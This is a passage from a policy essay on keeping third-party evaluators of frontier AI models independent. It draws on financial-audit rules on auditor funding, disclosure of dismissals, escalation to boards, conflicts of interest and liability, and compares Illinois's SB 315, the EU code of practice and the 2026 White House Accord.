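Brundage and colleagues want people to explore other ways of paying auditors urgently. The main options remove different pressures:

| Who pays | Pressure removed | Pressure left |
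|---|---|---|
| Developers, through a compulsory levy that a public body spends | A developer can't cut the fee after a bad report | Developers can lobby for a smaller levy |
| Government, from general taxes | As above | Ministers may want domestic companies to look safe |
| Insurers or large customers | The payer loses money if the evaluator misses a danger | The payer may test only the risks it cares about and keep the results private |
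| Donors | The developer has no fee to withdraw | Some donors hold shares in developers |

A levy seems the best of these for routine evaluations, because the companies that create the risk would pay for the tests. The levy has to be compulsory. If six developers paid equal shares into a voluntary pool, each could threaten to withdraw a sixth of the evaluators' income, and all six might prefer more lenient evaluators.

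The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) already requires large developers to pay a share of the state's costs of running the law. But each developer still hires and pays its own auditor. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and choose the auditors itself.

Public money doesn't solve the problem of access. Britain's AISI takes no fees from developers but still needs their cooperation to test unreleased models.

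### A public notice when an evaluator leaves

A listed American company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days. It must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained a modified opinion or a going-concern warning. It must also describe any serious disagreements with the auditor over that period about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, including those that were resolved. The company must then publish a letter from the departing auditor stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account.

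Requiring companies to disclose a change of auditor makes it harder to drop one quietly, but companies still dismiss auditors. The American dismissals that Carcello and Neal studied happened under such a requirement. It may have deterred other companies, but nobody can count the dismissals it prevented.

An AI version of this rule would apply whenever an evaluation ended early or a developer replaced its evaluator. Suppose a developer, Calder, stops a ten-day hacking test on day six, after the model has taken over the network twice. Calder would have four business days to publish a notice that it had ended the test four days early and that it and the evaluator disagreed about whether to count one of the runs. The evaluator would add a statement saying whether it thought the notice was accurate. Under a rule like this, companies in METR's pilot could not have withdrawn without disclosing it.

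The notice would also have to state whether Calder had hired a replacement, because Calder, unlike a listed company, can usually do without one. Someone has to record that the evaluation began, or Calder could later call it an informal chat. Evaluators could register each test with a public body on the first day, using a codename if the model is secret.

Some tests end early for ordinary reasons, such as a cancelled product, but readers will sometimes still suspect wrongdoing. The evaluator's statement should reduce that suspicion, since an evaluator with no complaint can say so.

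### Taking a finding over managers' heads

American auditors who suspect that a client has broken the law must follow a procedure in Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, it tells management and makes sure the audit committee knows.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers don't deal with it properly, and the auditor expects to have to modify its report or resign, it reports to the full board.
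3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

This takes some pressure off the auditor, who can tell an angry client that the law leaves no choice. It also stops managers from hiding the problem from their own board.

There is little evidence about how well the rule works. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, counted about 30 reports to the SEC in roughly the rule's first seven years, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The count could mean that most boards acted before the auditor had to go further, or that auditors avoided reaching the conclusion that would have forced them to report.

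For AI, the duty would need a different trigger, because having a dangerous capability is not illegal. It could apply when a confirmed result exceeds the developer's own published threshold, or when the evaluator has strong evidence that the developer's public safety claims are false. If Calder's managers did nothing within three days, the evaluator would report the result to the board. The board would then have one day to inform a named government agency, and if it didn't, the evaluator would inform the agency.

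A vague trigger such as "serious concerns" would be worse, because cautious evaluators would report everything and timid ones could always tell themselves that their concerns weren't serious enough.

### Limits on financial ties

American auditors can't own shares in a company they audit, take a fee that depends on the result, or keep the company's books and then audit them. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior finance job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. Anyone on the team who discusses a job with the client must leave the audit.

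AI evaluators could adopt the rules on shares and fees immediately. The rule on job talks would have removed one METR evaluator from the study of Anthropic's research speed, which seems right even if that person's work was flawless. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit work. A long one would keep scarce experts out of evaluation work in a field this small. Disclosing past jobs and banning current job talks would be a reasonable compromise.

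These limits remove personal rewards for a kind report, but they leave the client's power to hire and fire. The Gujarat experience suggests that this power matters more, since its three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't prevent widespread false reporting. (The limits may still be necessary. An auditor who owned part of the factory would hardly have been more honest.)

### Terms to agree before testing

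Most of these rules need a law, but evaluators can write some protections into their contracts now:

| Term | Pressure it removes | Possible wording for Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish conclusions | A veto | The evaluator may publish its verdict, the test conditions and the number of successes without Calder's consent |
| Deadline for comments | Stalling | Calder has ten business days to comment, after which the evaluator may publish |
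| Right to state that redactions matter | Hidden evidence | The evaluator may state what kind of material Calder removed and whether it affected the verdict |
| Protection from retaliation | Threats to access, fees or staff | Calder will give the evaluator access to its next two major models, whatever the report concludes, and will not sue over findings published in good faith |

The right to describe redactions has the best record so far, though that record comes from only a few reports. METR used this right in the report on Anthropic's research speed, which probably made it easier for Byrne's parliamentary committee to ask for the missing evidence, but Anthropic has not handed it over.

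Retaliation is hard to prove, because if Calder stops inviting an evaluator, it can always say the schedules didn't match. If Calder promises the evaluator access to its next two models, there is no need to argue about its motives, at least until the second one is out. In the earlier reporting rule, halving the expected harm from losing access would lower the threshold for reporting a danger from 30% to 20%.

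An evaluator that insists on all four terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement, which would stop companies from shopping for a more obliging auditor. A few of the best evaluators could start by agreeing on a contract and publishing it. Developers could still go elsewhere, but journalists and customers could ask them why.

### When evaluators can be sued

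A developer might sue an evaluator over a false alarm or a leaked secret. Investors or victims of an attack might sue over a danger the evaluator missed. Fear of being sued by the developer encourages evaluators to stay silent, while fear of being sued by victims encourages them to test harder but also to issue needless warnings.

Some evidence from auditing suggests that liability for missed problems affects what auditors report. In 1995 the US Congress made it harder for investors to win lawsuits against auditors. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) found that auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that went bankrupt after the change than about those that went bankrupt before it. Auditors may have become lazier or less honest, or they may have stopped issuing warnings that served only to protect themselves. A sample of bankrupt companies can't show which explanation is right,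 because it leaves out false alarms, which are warnings about companies that survived.

Unlimited liability would probably make small evaluators evasive. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $5 million a year and sees a 1 in 200 chance of missing something that leads to $1 billion of damage. Its expected liability is $5 million, its entire annual budget. It would have to turn down the work or add so many disclaimers to its reports that they would be useless.

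It makes more sense to judge evaluators on how they worked than on whether they turned out to be right. An evaluator that followed a preregistered plan, kept its logs and stated its limits should be protected even if another team later elicits stronger capabilities from the model, but one that concealed a successful attack should not be. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours (legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing) for auditors who follow established best practice. Section 10A gives financial auditors a narrow version of this protection, shielding them from private lawsuits over what they write in their reports to the board and the SEC.

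A safe harbour could also encourage evaluators to do only the minimum it requires. The standard should therefore require them to keep testing while the model's score is still rising, or to state prominently that the score was still rising when they stopped.

### What is in force or promised

None of the three main schemes would guarantee that the public hears about a dangerous capability:

| Scheme | Status | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | Must adverse findings be published? |
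|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, with yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | The developer | Material breaches of the law's requirements, with redactions; not capability findings as such |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use since August 2025 | The developer | No; full results go to regulators, with at most a summary for the public |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The developer | No dated commitment to publish them |

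Illinois has the strongest rules. It is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the results. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site.

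The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements, including its own published safety policy, rather than testing the model. If Calder's model could take over a company network but Calder had done everything its policy required, the auditor would report that Calder had complied. The auditor would have to describe and explain the breach if Calder had skipped safeguards that the policy promised at that level of capability.

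Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must justify the redactions, as in California, but Illinois law doesn't give the auditor a right to state publicly whether the redactions matter. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, so the law doesn't guarantee a full version to anyone outside the developer and the auditor.

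The law doesn't require a public notice when a developer drops its auditor. Its whistleblower protections cover some of the developer's employees but not the auditor's. Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a first fine would cost even the smallest company covered less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The law could still help evaluators because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Calder would be taking a legal risk if it announced that an evaluator had found its model safe when the evaluator hadn't.

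The EU code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. The results go to the EU's AI Office, and developers publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

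The code also requires developers to assess whether their risk management is adequate and report the results to their board or an equivalent body. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that this requirement doesn't place direct obligations on an outside assurance provider.

The code is better on retaliation. Developers promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test a model after release and publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow rules on responsible conduct. Developers can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These commitments resemble two of the contract terms above, but evaluators who test a model before its release still have to negotiate their own.

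The White House Accord has the nearest deadlines. Six companies signed the voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The deadlines followed in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

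Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company can also choose its auditor a month before its standards are due, so an auditor may sign up without knowing what standards it will be auditing against. The board committee could be a useful place for an auditor to take a finding that managers have ignored, but only if the auditor has the right to speak to it without managers present. The companies could include that right in the contracts they sign this month and publish those contracts when they name their auditors.
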